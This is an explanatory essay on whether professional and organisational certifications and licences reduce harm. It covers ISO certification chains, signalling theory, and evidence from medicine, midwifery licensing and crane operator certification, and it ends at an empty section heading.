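# Do professional and organisational certifications improve safety, and what does that imply for AI?

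## What is a certificate, and how could it make anything safer?

A certificate is a written statement by an outside body that a person, organisation or product meets a stated standard. Surgeons, welders, chemical plants and firms that store other people's data hold certificates, and companies can now get one for how they manage AI under a standard called ISO/IEC 42001. Safety is a large part of the case for many of these schemes. Researchers have measured whether certificate holders actually cause fewer injuries, deaths and security breaches, mostly in medicine, workplaces and computer security.

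Suppose a refinery needs a maintenance contractor and has two bids at about the same price. One bidder has a certificate for its safety management and the other has none. The refinery can be certain only that an auditor examined the first firm and found enough evidence that it met the standard. It would like to infer that this firm has fewer accidents, and it may well be right. That could be because preparing for the audit made the firm safer, or because the firm had been careful for years and found the certificate easy to get. The difference doesn't matter to the refinery, which gets a careful contractor either way, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to require every contractor to be certified. If the certified firms were already careful, the requirement might only give careless firms certificates without making them more careful.

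### Certificates, licences and accreditation

Licensing is a legal rule that nobody may do certain work without official permission. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses* explains that, for individuals, the US government distinguishes licences from certifications by who issues them. A government agency issues a licence, which gives legal authority to work, while a non-governmental body issues a certification, which is based on an examination and gives no such authority. An IT technician can work without a certification if the customer is willing, but a teacher cannot work without a licence where the law requires one. Both are credentials, and some people hold both, such as board-certified doctors, who are licensed to practise and certified in a specialty. Licences are far more common, with 21.5% of US wage and salary workers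 holding one in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while 2.4% held a certification and no licence.

Accreditation sits one level up. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as formal recognition by an independent body that a certification body operates according to international standards. (Hospitals are the confusing exception. In health care, "accreditation" means approval of the hospital itself.)

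A certificate for a person is also quite different from one for an organisation. Personal certification is about competence, and the bodies that grant it have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17024. The third edition is ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026). iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Brings New Benchmark for Personnel Certification Bodies* (2026) lists changes including tighter conflict-of-interest safeguards and new controls on the use of AI in certifying people.

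Organisations usually get certified against a management-system standard, which covers how they set policies, assess risks and correct faults, not how safe their products are. Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, published as ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015). Under it, a certificate is meant to show that the management system meets the requirements, is in effect, and can consistently achieve the organisation's "stated policy and objectives". The organisation sets those objectives itself, so two certified contractors can have quite different accident rates without either breaching the standard. A certificate also covers only the products, sites and activities in its scope, so the refinery should check that the scope includes the crew it is about to hire.

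### Who checks whom, and who pays

An ISO certificate depends on a chain of organisations. ISO writes the standards but doesn't certify anyone. Certification bodies, most of them private companies such as BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV, audit applicants and issue the certificates. Accreditation bodies, usually national ones, assess the certification bodies. DNV's *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* describes these assessments as typically annual, and a certification body that keeps falling short can lose its accredited status. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another. Two international associations coordinated this peer evaluation until 1 January 2026, when a single one replaced them, according to the IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026).

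The upper links are generally voluntary. According to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, certification bodies can choose whether to seek accreditation. ISO cautions that an unaccredited certifier is not necessarily disreputable, but a genuine-looking certificate can come from a certifier that nobody has checked. Buyers can look up accredited certificates in CertSearch, a public database.

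The client pays the certification body, which pays for its own accreditation. The refinery, which relies on the result, pays neither. ISO concedes in the 2015 rulebook that the client's payment is "a potential threat to impartiality". ACCREDIA (2019), Italy's accreditation body, singled out certifiers with few clients or one dominant client, because they need the revenue from every client.

ISO requires a certifier to identify and document its conflicts of interest, and to refuse the work where a conflict is unacceptable, such as when its own subsidiary applies for certification. A certifier also may not advise a client on building a management system for a fee and then audit that system. Under these rules, the client still chooses and pays its auditor.

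ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines a first-party assessment as one in which a firm vouches for itself, and a second-party assessment as one in which a customer inspects its supplier. Certification is a third-party assessment, made by an assessor who is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using what the supplier sells. The refinery would probably learn more by sending its own inspectors to both bidders, but it would have to pay for that, and so would every other customer of the two firms. A single audit for all of them is cheaper, provided that they can rely on it.

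ISO's 2015 rulebook makes fairly modest claims for certification. Its overall aim is to give confidence that a management system fulfils specified requirements. Auditors check only samples, so an audit doesn't guarantee full conformity, and the client remains responsible for results. Customers can find out whether a certificate is valid, suspended or withdrawn, but the certifier must keep the client's confidential information to itself, so the refinery generally learns that the client passed but not how narrowly.

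### Four ways to reduce harm

A certificate could still reduce harm by steering buyers towards safer suppliers, keeping incompetent ones out of the work, teaching applicants something while they prepare, or giving holders something to lose. Economists have developed a theory for each of these, though mostly about quality in general rather than accidents.

Steering matters because buyers often cannot see quality. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars to show how this can stop trade altogether. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars have the same price, *p*, and only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2 and is worth 0.75*p*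 to a buyer. Because this is less than *p* at any price, nobody buys a car.

Real markets rarely collapse this completely, but the refinery's two bidders face the same pressure. If customers cannot distinguish careful contractors from careless ones, they will not pay extra for care, and the firm that spends money on care loses bids. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licensing among the institutions that counteract the problem. He also noted, writing about schools, that the certifier has to be credible.

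Credibility depends partly on cost. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies signals, which are costly, visible acts from which outsiders can infer a quality they cannot observe. In its example, less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. An employer who cannot tell them apart pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching *y\** costs a less able worker *y\** and an able worker half that. The less able worker forgoes the education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, which means *y\** is above 1. The able worker gets it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means *y\** is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

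If both groups had the same costs, everyone would get the education when the threshold was below 1, and nobody would when it was above 1. Either way, the employer couldn't tell the groups apart. A signal can therefore separate the good from the bad only if it costs the bad more.

The condition seems plausible for some safety certificates but not for others. If auditors insist on machine guards and trained supervisors, a careless firm must spend more to pass, because a careful firm already has them. If auditors mainly read a manual, both firms can hire the same consultant to write it for the same fee. Spence added in a footnote that signalling costs can be related to one kind of ability and not another, so a certificate could be an excellent signal of record-keeping but a poor signal of accident prevention.

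In Spence's example, education makes nobody more productive. The two types of worker produce 1 and 2 with or without schooling, so a signal can be perfectly informative without improving anyone. Sorting suppliers by safety reduces harm only if the safer ones then get more of the work, or the more dangerous part of it.

A minimum standard bars anyone who falls below it. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Leland found that quality can deteriorate quite generally where buyers know less than sellers (the "lemons" problem), and that a minimum standard raises welfare in a number of cases. He also found that a profession setting its own standard will probably set it too high. Later theorists have been less favourable to licensing. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that the lemons problem is general but concluded that it does not by itself justify a minimum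 standard, which may or may not be socially desirable. In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, from *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* (2019), removing charlatans leaves consumers worse off because the remaining producers face less competition. These results concern overall welfare, including prices, so a standard that is too high in Leland's sense can still make each job safer for the people who can afford it. A voluntary certificate bars nobody by law, and excludes the incompetent only to the extent that customers insist on it.

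A certificate could improve safety by requiring people to learn. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treats a licence as a required minimum of training. It is meant to ease moral hazard, the temptation for practitioners to cut corners when clients cannot judge their work, because more training makes high-quality service easier to sustain. In this model, licensing benefits clients who value quality highly, at the expense of those who would have preferred something cheaper. Certification, which tells clients how much training someone has, can also backfire, because people may train more than they should just to show that they have trained. Organisations learn less formally. For example, managers who have to list a plant's hazards before an audit may find some they did not know about.

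Finally, holders may act more safely because they fear losing their certificate. Akerlof observed that a brand name lets customers retaliate by no longer buying. Similarly, a certifier can suspend a certificate, withdraw it or narrow its scope. This works only if the certifier is willing to act, and withdrawing a certificate risks losing a paying client. Public licensing boards do not depend on any one licensee in this way, yet Econlib's *Occupational Licensing* describes their failure to discipline licensees as perhaps the most frequent criticism of licensing. The boards tend to pursue unlicensed practitioners more vigorously.

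Only teaching and fear would make a given contractor safer after certification than before, because they change how that firm or person works, whereas steering and exclusion change who does the work.

### Selection and treatment

That difference is also the main difficulty in the evidence. The following invented figures show injuries per 100 workers per year at two groups of sites, one of which gets certified between the two measurements.

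| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that get certified | 7.5 | 6 |
| Sites that do not | 10 | 10 |

Someone who sees only the right-hand column finds 6 injuries at certified sites against 10 at the others, and may report that certified sites are 40% safer. That is true and useful to the refinery. But the certified sites already had 2.5 fewer injuries before their audits. This part of the gap of 4 is the selection effect, which existed because safer sites sought the certificate. The remaining 1.5 is the treatment effect, the change that getting certified caused. It is a 20% fall from the 7.5 injuries these sites started with.

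A government that made certification compulsory could hope for about the 20% reduction at the other sites, from 10 to 8. Even that assumes that firms forced to certify would respond as well as firms that volunteered.

Selection can also be adverse, meaning that the less safe are the most eager to get a certificate. If the certified sites had started at 12.5 and improved by the same 20%, they would end at 10, level with the uncertified sites, and the simple comparison would show no benefit. So simply comparing holders with non-holders can overstate the treatment effect or hide it.

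Researchers have several ways to separate the two. One is matching, in which they compare each certified site with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and, ideally, injury history. Matching accounts only for recorded differences, and the data seldom include a manager's attitude to risk.

Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. Here the certified sites changed by −1.5 and the others by 0, so the estimate is −1.5. If the uncertified sites had improved from 10 to 9 over the same years, the estimate would have been −0.5. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without certification. This assumption can fail if firms seek certificates just after an unusually bad year and would have recovered anyway.

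In a natural experiment, some outside event decides who gets the certificate. One state may introduce a licence years before its neighbour, or candidates may score a point above or below the pass mark. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that nothing else differed between the two groups, and the results of a pass-mark study apply mainly to borderline candidates.

A randomised trial assigns certification, or an offer of help with it, at random, so the groups are alike on average even in ways nobody measured. This is the most convincing design and the hardest to arrange, partly because it needs so many participants. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the fall from 7.5 to 6, a trial would need roughly 4,700 workers in each group for a year, and more if injuries cluster by site. To detect a 20% fall in deaths from 5 per 100,000 workers a year, it would need about 7 million in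 each group.

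## Do certified doctors, nurses and other professionals do safer work?

Much of the research on certified professionals concerns American doctors with a board certificate in a specialty such as surgery. The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS, 2024) reports that nearly a million doctors hold these certificates, which its 24 member boards issue. In a 2018 survey of 850 people who check doctors' credentials for hospitals, 71% said their hospital required certification.

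The claim that a hard examination identifies people who work more safely is separate from the claim that holding a certificate, or having to renew it, makes people work more safely. The first claim is enough for a patient choosing a surgeon, as it was for the refinery, but a board that makes doctors renew every ten years also needs renewal to improve doctors or remove those who have fallen behind.

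### Holders and non-holders

An early systematic review by Sharp and colleagues (2002) found only 13 usable papers, with 33 relevant findings. Certified doctors did better in 16, worse in three and no differently in 14. The physician Eric Grosch replied in *Does specialty board certification influence clinical outcomes?* (2006) that these data showed no credible link between certification and the quality of care, and that Sharp's team had recommended certification anyway. He also pointed out, in Roswell Park's *Is Board Certification Overrated?*, that two members of the team were ABMS executives at the time. Grosch's conclusion that "no evidence" supports a benefit seems too strong given a tally of 16 to three, but the tally doesn't show how large the differences were or what caused them.

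Later comparisons are larger. Among older Americans who had part of the colon removed by a surgeon in their first five years of practice, 4.9% died within 30 days if the surgeon was certified and 6.1% if not, after adjustment for differences between patients, procedures and hospitals. However, only 191 of the 4,430 surgeons were uncertified. When almost all surgeons are certified, the few who aren't may differ from the rest in many other ways.

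*Trends in the Outcomes of Advanced Hepatobiliary‐Pancreatic Surgery* found that deaths after major operations on the liver, bile ducts and pancreas in Japan fell at similar rates for certified and uncertified surgeons. If the odds of death with an uncertified surgeon in 2014 are set at 1, the odds with a certified surgeon that year were 0.82, a gap that could have been chance. By 2020 the odds had fallen by about 36% with certified surgeons, to 0.52, and by 33% with uncertified surgeons, to 0.67. Most of the improvement must have come from something that affected both groups.

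For nurses, the best-known result comes from Kendall-Gallagher, Aiken and colleagues (2011), who combined nurse surveys with the records of about 1.3 million surgical patients in 652 hospitals. Patients had 2% lower odds of dying within 30 days in hospitals where the share of nurses with both a bachelor's degree and a specialty certificate was ten percentage points higher. The odds were 6% lower for the same difference in the share of nurses with a bachelor's degree. Certificates made no detectable difference among nurses without the degree. The study compared hospitals, so the lower odds might reflect other things that hospitals with many certified nurses do well.

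Ryamukuru and colleagues (2026) linked 42,078 patients in four South Carolina hospitals to the 2,683 nurses who cared for them. According to AONL's summary of the study, patients who received more of their care from certified nurses had lower odds of dying in hospital, getting pressure ulcers, and having catheter-related bacteria in the urine or blood. But nobody assigned the nurses to patients at random, and nurses who get certified may well have been more careful beforehand.

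The gap is much wider in restaurant kitchens. *Systematic Environmental Evaluations To Identify Food Safety Differences between Outbreak and Nonoutbreak Restaurants* (Hedberg, Smith and colleagues, 2006) compared 22 restaurants that had had an outbreak of food-borne illness with 347 that had not. A kitchen manager with a food safety certificate worked at 71% of the restaurants without an outbreak, but at only 32% of those with one. The odds of an outbreak were therefore about 80% lower at restaurants with a certified manager.

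Certification could plausibly prevent outbreaks, because an infected person handling food contributed to 65% of them, and a manager who has learned why that is dangerous can send the person home. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also found the two groups of restaurants similar in chain ownership, number of meals served and sick pay, among other things. Still, the 32% figure represents only seven of the 22 restaurants, and an owner who pays for a certified manager probably cares more about hygiene in general. An 80% effect would be surprisingly large for a short course and a test, so selection probably accounts for a good part of it.

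The CDC endorsed certification for kitchen managers on the strength of this study, saying that it "may provide a protective effect".

Online certification costs about $179 a person, while an outbreak costs a restaurant between $4,000 and $2.2 million, according to CDC's *Kitchen Manager Certification*. So the CDC's endorsement of certification is probably sensible even if selection explains most of the gap.

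### High scores and low scores

Comparing doctors with high and low examination scores avoids the problem that the few who never get certified are unusual, because everyone in the comparison has taken the same examination. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes*, by Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), made this comparison for 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, the doctors who manage patients' care during a hospital stay. It covered 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, and divided the doctors into quarters by their score on the first certification examination in internal medicine. It adjusted for the patients' characteristics, the doctors' experience and the year. It also adjusted for differences between hospitals, so the result can't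 simply reflect high scorers getting jobs at better ones.

The seven-day death rate was 8.0% lower for patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores than for patients of those in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). About 3.5% of the patients died within seven days, so the difference was roughly three deaths per 1,000 hospital stays. At 30 days the relative difference was only 3.5%, but 8.8% of patients had died by then, so the absolute difference was still about three deaths per 1,000. The high scorers' patients apparently weren't just dying a week or two later. They were also 9.3% less likely to be readmitted within seven days, although this difference had disappeared by 30 days.

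Gray and colleagues repeated the analysis using the ratings that training programmes gave the doctors at the end of residency. Doctors with high overall ratings did no better on any outcome than doctors with low ones. The seven-day death rate was 2.7% higher among the highly rated doctors' patients, a difference well within what chance could produce. The trainers' ratings therefore did not predict deaths, as the written examination had. This counts in favour of examinations, since the obvious alternative is to ask people who have worked with the doctors.

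Scores on the US medical licensing exams (USMLE) show a similar pattern. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) studied 150,907 patients of 1,744 doctors in Pennsylvania who had one of five conditions, including heart failure, pneumonia and stroke. Patients whose doctor had scored one standard deviation higher had 6% lower odds of dying in hospital (confidence interval 1% to 11%). The true relationship may be stronger, because people who failed the exams never became doctors and so aren't in the data.

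In the same data, differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in the likelihood of death, compared with 12% for differences between hospitals. Board certification made no statistically significant difference once the model included the doctor's examination score and other characteristics. The estimated odds of death were still about 14% lower for certified doctors' patients, so this result doesn't rule out a real benefit, but it does suggest that the score provides much of the information that a certificate would.

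The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) now offers doctors an alternative to a single examination every ten years. They answer up to 30 questions every three months and learn at once whether they were right. In newer work, ABIM (2025) reports that patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter had an 8% lower seven-day death rate than patients of those in the bottom quarter, or 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 hospital stays. The study covered more than 4,000 hospitalists and 260,000 stays. But the researchers used deaths from the two years *before* each doctor started the questions, so answering them cannot have made that care safer. The scores reflected a difference that already existed, as a signal in Spence's sense does.

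Interested parties produced most of this evidence. Gray works for ABIM, and three of Abulela's four authors, including Jurich, work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which manages the licensing examination's data. This calls for some caution, but the pattern is hard to dismiss because it appears in two different examinations. The claim that a hard examination predicts safer work seems well supported for American hospital doctors, though the effect is modest.

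It is less clear how far this applies to the certificate itself. Patients usually learn only that a doctor passed, and comparing the top and bottom quarters is not the same as comparing doctors who passed with those who failed. The examinations also test mostly what doctors know and how they reason, so they presumably predict how well a surgeon diagnoses better than how steady the surgeon's hands are. ABMS acknowledges that, without direct observation of doctors at work, certification has "leaned heavily" on tests of this kind.

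### Does having to renew make doctors safer?

Doctors who renew their certificates do better on some measures than doctors who do not. *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* compares 1,260 general internists, all first certified in 1991, by whether they had kept up their certificates 20 years later. Hui and Shroff (2018) report that the doctors who had kept them up did better on measures of whether patients received recommended care. The American Board of Surgery reports that, among 15,500 general surgeons, those who renewed on time were less likely to lose a medical licence later.

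But these doctors chose whether to renew. Those who let their certificates lapse may have been less organised, losing interest in the work or afraid of failing. We would expect both results even if renewal taught doctors nothing.

A rule change makes it possible to avoid this problem. ABIM used to certify internists for life, but in 1990 it began issuing certificates that doctors had to renew every ten years. Those who already had lifelong certificates kept them. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (Gray et al., 2014) compared 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to renew in 2001, with 974 certified in 1989, who never had to.

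A doctor's group depended mostly on the year they finished training. Careless and careful doctors certified in 1991 all faced the requirement, so the two groups should have contained similar numbers of each. The remaining difference was two years of experience, which matters little for doctors about a decade into their careers. Gray and colleagues strengthened the comparison with difference-in-differences.

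Their main outcome was hospital admissions for conditions that good outpatient care can often keep under control. The unadjusted figures were as follows.

| | 1999–2000 | 2002–2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable admissions per 1,000 patients a year, doctors who had to renew | 37.9 | 61.8 | +23.9 |
| Avoidable admissions per 1,000 patients a year, doctors with lifelong certificates | 37.0 | 61.4 | +24.4 |
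| Cost per patient a year, doctors who had to renew | $5,157 | $7,633 | +$2,476 |
| Cost per patient a year, doctors with lifelong certificates | $5,133 | $7,793 | +$2,660 |

Admissions rose steeply in both groups, presumably in part because the patients were getting older. After adjustment, the requirement made a difference of 0.1 admissions per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more. Rates were above 60 per 1,000, so the requirement is unlikely to have prevented more than about 3% of these admissions. But costs grew more slowly for the doctors who had to renew, by $167 per patient a year, or about 2.5% of the average cost. ABMS attributes the saving mostly to more efficient testing and management of patients. The saving is worthwhile, especially as the requirement didn't measurably increase admissions, but it isn't a gain in safety.

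An interview about the study, *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014), describes the results as neither supporting nor ruling out an effect on quality. For avoidable admissions, this slightly overstates the case for the requirement, since the interval rules out more than a small benefit. It is a fairer description of outcomes the study didn't cover, such as missed diagnoses. The comparison is also limited because doctors with lifelong certificates could renew voluntarily, and any who did would have made the groups more alike. Both groups had passed the original examination, so the study tests only renewal, not whether getting certified in the first place makes a doctor safer.

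Hayes, Jackson and colleagues (2014) used the same rule change but made a weaker comparison in *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*. They compared 71 internists whose certificates expire with 34 who hold lifelong ones, all at four hospitals for military veterans, on ten measures of care such as cancer screening, blood pressure control and aspirin after a heart attack. They found no significant difference on any measure.

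Not all of these doctors got certified close to the cut-off, though, so those with lifelong certificates were generally older. Hayes and colleagues adjusted for years since certification, but that number largely determines which kind of certificate a doctor has, so the two are hard to separate. Some of the estimates are also very imprecise. For aspirin, the odds of giving the right treatment could have been anywhere from 42% lower to 68% higher. The study included 105 doctors, too few to establish that renewal has no effect on the quality of care. NBPAS, a rival certifier that holds this view, nevertheless published a comment saying that the study "completely and simply" supports it.

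The two studies give the second claim little support. The better study makes a large effect on avoidable admissions very unlikely, and neither study measured deaths.

### The boards' reply

ABMS doesn't dispute the null results. Its review includes Hayes and colleagues and a study that found no link between renewal and deaths within 30 days of a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. But it argues that a larger body of work finds better adherence to guidelines, safer prescribing and fewer disciplinary actions among doctors who renew or score well. Most of these studies compare doctors who chose to renew with those who did not, or high scorers with low scorers. They are evidence that renewal and high scores predict better performance, but ABMS tends to count them as evidence that the programme improves performance.

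One of them does suggest that knowledge itself matters. When guidelines turned against routine opioids for new back pain, internists with high scores were less likely than those with low scores to prescribe them. Knowing about the change would explain this result more directly than general conscientiousness would.

This fits the boards' theoretical case for regular testing, which is quite good. Doctors' knowledge declines with time since training, and the least skilled doctors are the worst at noticing gaps in their own knowledge. If doctors choose their own courses, they may never study what they have forgotten. People also remember material better after being tested on it than after rereading it. If knowledge prevents deaths and testing maintains knowledge, regular testing should prevent some deaths. But the total effect could still be tiny, for example because most doctors look up what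 they have forgotten or because they forget it again soon after the examination.

The most direct evidence for improvement comes from projects that earned doctors credit towards renewing their certificates. Children's doctors who worked together on such projects reduced bloodstream infections in intensive care and deaths after heart surgery. It is unclear how much certification contributed, since hospitals run similar projects for their own reasons. One study was designed to isolate the boards' contribution by comparing a renewal module on diabetes and high blood pressure, a Medicare payment incentive, and the two combined. Care improved in all three groups. ABMS interprets this as an independent effect of the module, but care could have been improving everywhere at the time.

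In a national survey of more than 4,500 doctors published in 2016, only 14% said that the renewal activities were worth the time and effort. Between 2014 and 2021, all the boards introduced alternatives to the single examination, mostly short sets of questions with immediate feedback. These seem more likely to teach doctors something than one examination every ten years. When the Zika virus arrived, for instance, the obstetrics board could use the new system to send its doctors information about the virus and check whether they had learned it.

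Because of this change, results from the old programme, whether null or favourable, may not apply to the new one. ABMS says that nearly all the evidence predates the new programme, and in 2024 its research foundation began paying outside researchers to study the new version. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* (Peri and Eisenberg, 2025) still found a lack of concrete evidence that renewal improves doctors' knowledge or their patients' outcomes.

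## Does making a licence or certificate compulsory protect the public?

When a law makes a licence compulsory, careless practitioners have to get one as well as careful ones. Researchers can then compare the whole trade before and after the law, so the result can't be explained by careful practitioners being more likely to volunteer for certification. They can also count harm across the whole population, including people who gave up the service because it became too expensive. A comparison of certified and uncertified practitioners leaves those people out.

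Some problems remain. A state that starts licensing midwives may be cleaning up its water in the same years. Legislatures may also act after a run of bad years that would have ended anyway. New laws often exempt people already doing the work, so the full effect can take years to appear.

### Midwives, 1900 to 1940

The best evidence that a licence can save lives comes from American midwifery a century ago. Most women then gave birth at home, with either a doctor or a midwife in sole charge. About 700 mothers died for every 100,000 live births, roughly half from puerperal fever, an infection that birth attendants could carry on their hands.

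Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began to require midwives to hold a licence. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used difference-in-differences to compare maternal deaths in these states with those in states without such a law. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%, or about 44 per 100,000 births. The estimate changed little after adjusting for the number of doctors, women's right to vote, water and milk quality, and each state's existing trend. With all these adjustments, the confidence interval is about 3% to 12%.

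They also checked for other explanations. Deaths were not already falling faster in the years just before a law. Deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth didn't fall, which they should have if doctors and hospitals had simply become cleaner everywhere in the licensing states. Deaths recorded under kidney disease and other likely alternatives didn't rise, which suggests that midwives weren't hiding deaths under those causes to protect their licences.

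The size of the effect is harder to judge. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War, so a 7% fall in deaths overall would mean an 18% fall among their own patients, if their share of births stayed the same. By 1935 their share was at most 13%, so even the 6% fall that Anderson and colleagues estimate for the years after 1919 would require nearly halving deaths among midwives' patients. A Swedish estimate for trained midwives is about that large, so this isn't impossible, but some of the later decline may have had another cause. The city records are another reason for caution, because the estimated fall shrinks from about 20% to 6.7% after adjustment for each city's trend, which means many of the cities with licensing were already improving.

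Some states, however, exempted midwives who had practised for long enough, which would hide part of the benefit at first. The effect did grow, from about 6–7% in the first couple of years to 8–11% after five years or more.

The laws were often undemanding. In eight of the 18 states with usable records from before and after their law took effect, a midwife could qualify through basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Even the least demanding laws reduced deaths by about 5%. The effect may have been larger where midwives had to graduate from a recognised school, but that difference could be due to chance.

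A 1920 account describes midwives' instruction in South Carolina as mostly "what not to do", along with simple rules of cleanliness. Several states prohibited midwives from using forceps or giving drugs, and some required them to call a doctor when labour was abnormal. Deaths from puerperal fever and from other causes both fell, which suggests that midwives learned to get help in time as well as to wash their hands.

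Licensing midwives today is quite a different intervention. Kiser studied US births from 1989 to 2021 in states that began licensing midwives who are not nurses. These laws gave mothers more choice of provider, and home births rose by 20–30%, mostly among college-educated mothers and low-risk pregnancies. Kiser found little evidence of any effect, good or bad, on the health of mothers or babies.

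### Dentists and social workers

Most modern research concerns smaller changes, because the occupations studied already require licences. All US states license dentists, for example, but some make it much harder to enter the profession. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, used these differences to study the dental health of young Air Force recruits.

According to NBER's *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health*, Kleiner and Kudrle classed a state as heavily regulated if fewer than 80% of candidates passed its licensing examination and it restricted the entry of dentists from other states. Lightly regulated states passed more than 90% and were more open to dentists licensed elsewhere. Kleiner and Kudrle found that recruits who had grown up in heavily regulated states had no better teeth, but that dental services there cost more.

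Recruits are a good group to study because they include people who rarely saw a dentist. If strict licensing improved treatment but made some families skip it, recruits' teeth would reflect both effects. But the study compares states with each other, not the same state before and after a new law. States where people had worse teeth might have adopted stricter rules, which would hide a benefit. The study also didn't test what would happen if anyone could practise dentistry.

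A federal rule on nursing homes provides a cleaner comparison. Homes with more than 120 beds must employ at least one full-time qualified social worker, while smaller homes can rely on unlicensed staff. Bowblis and Smith (2021), in *Occupational Licensing of Social Services and Nursing Home Quality*, compared homes just above the threshold with homes just below it. A home with 121 beds should otherwise be much like one with 119, so a jump in quality at the threshold would be evidence that the requirement works. (The comparison would be less reliable if the worse-run homes deliberately stopped at 120 beds.)

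Bowblis and Smith found no broad improvement in care from licensing social workers in nursing homes. In a summary of the work (2019), they suggest that licensing one more member of staff may add little, because nursing homes already employ other licensed professionals and the law already requires them to provide adequate social services. They expect licensing to have more effect in occupations where nothing else regulates quality, and they note that social workers might improve things that are hard to measure.

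### Crane operators

Crane certification is more relevant to catastrophic accidents, and its reported benefits are much larger. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, based its 2010 rule requiring crane operators to be certified mainly on expert opinion, but it also cited supporting figures from Ontario and California.

Ontario introduced compulsory training and certification for crane operators in 1979. The programme was fairly demanding, with an apprenticeship, classroom teaching, and written and practical exams. Crane and rigging deaths fell from 8.5 a year in the decade before to about two a year over the next 24 years. But construction was getting safer in general, so some of this fall would have happened anyway. OSHA also gives crane deaths as a share of all construction deaths, so we can work out how many other construction workers died.

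| Ontario | Crane and rigging deaths per year | Other construction deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1978 | 8.5 | about 34 |
| 1979–1990 | 3.5 | about 22 |
| 1991–2002 | 0.75 | about 18 |

If crane deaths had fallen only as fast as the others, there would have been about 5.5 a year in 1979–1990 instead of 3.5. So the general trend explains a good part of the first drop, but not all of it. A trade association argued that the real cause was Ontario's power to fine individual workers. OSHA replied that these fines began only in 1990, which makes them an unlikely cause of the first drop, though they could have contributed to the second.

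This is still a weak basis for a causal claim. Annual figures from before 1979 would show whether crane deaths were already falling faster than other deaths, but OSHA gives only the average for the decade. Cranes may also have improved more than other equipment.

The California figures cover a much shorter period. In the three years before certification became compulsory for crane operators in June 2005, the state had ten fatal crane accidents and 30 injury cases, according to NCCCO's *California Crane Fatalities Drop After Certification Introduced* (2008). In the three years after, it had two fatal accidents and 13 injury cases. NCCCO is the main US certifier of crane operators, so it has an interest in the result, but the count came from the state's safety agency.

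Nobody adjusted these figures for trend or compared them with another state. Crane deaths were falling nationally by about 4% a year, which would have reduced ten deaths only to about nine. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If the risk had stayed the same, 12 deaths would split ten before the rule and two after, or more unevenly in that direction, only about 2% of the time. But the three years before the rule may have been unusually bad, and part of the later period fell in the housing slump. Injuries from falling or swinging loads dropped from 18 to three, but injuries from overturned cranes rose from five to six. Cranes overturn when operators overload them or set them up on poor ground, mistakes that an operator's test ought to help prevent.

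The most informative crane study is the National Safety Council's *Certification in Crane Operations*, published in August 2026 with the certifier's foundation. US construction averaged 36 crane deaths a year in 1997–2010 and 17.4 a year after that, a fall of about half. That fall alone doesn't show that the rule OSHA issued in 2010 reduced deaths. Deaths had been falling by 4% a year since 1997, and the analysis found no statistically significant departure from that trend in 2010 or 2018.

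The second date is the relevant one for compulsory certification, because OSHA repeatedly postponed the deadline, eventually to November 2018. Only four later years have usable figures, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Many operators had also been certified long before then because of state laws, insurers or customers. The National Safety Council therefore argues that certification may have contributed gradually to the long decline. That is possible, but we would equally expect a steady decline if better equipment and site management had caused it. Crane death rates in construction fell 71% between 1997 and 2024, compared with 26% for workplace deaths in general. Crane deaths can evidently fall much faster than other workplace deaths without a visible drop when a rule takes effect, which makes the Ontario comparison less persuasive.

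The same study found that 91% of respondents thought certified colleagues made sites safer. This adds almost no evidence that they do, because the survey went to a mailing list of about 42,500 people who were themselves certified, and the analysis included only 376 replies.

OSHA became more cautious about what a certificate can do. Its 2010 rule would have ended employers' separate duty to check that crane operators were competent once certification became compulsory. Many in the industry called this a step backwards, and some compared certification to a learner's permit. OSHA's *Cranes and Derricks in Construction* (2018) kept the employers' duty, because certification alone does not ensure that someone can operate every crane safely. It also dropped a requirement for separate certificates by lifting capacity, which OSHA decided had added costs without improving safety. A compulsory certificate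 can therefore reduce safety if it replaces a check by someone who has watched the person work.

### How often studies find a benefit

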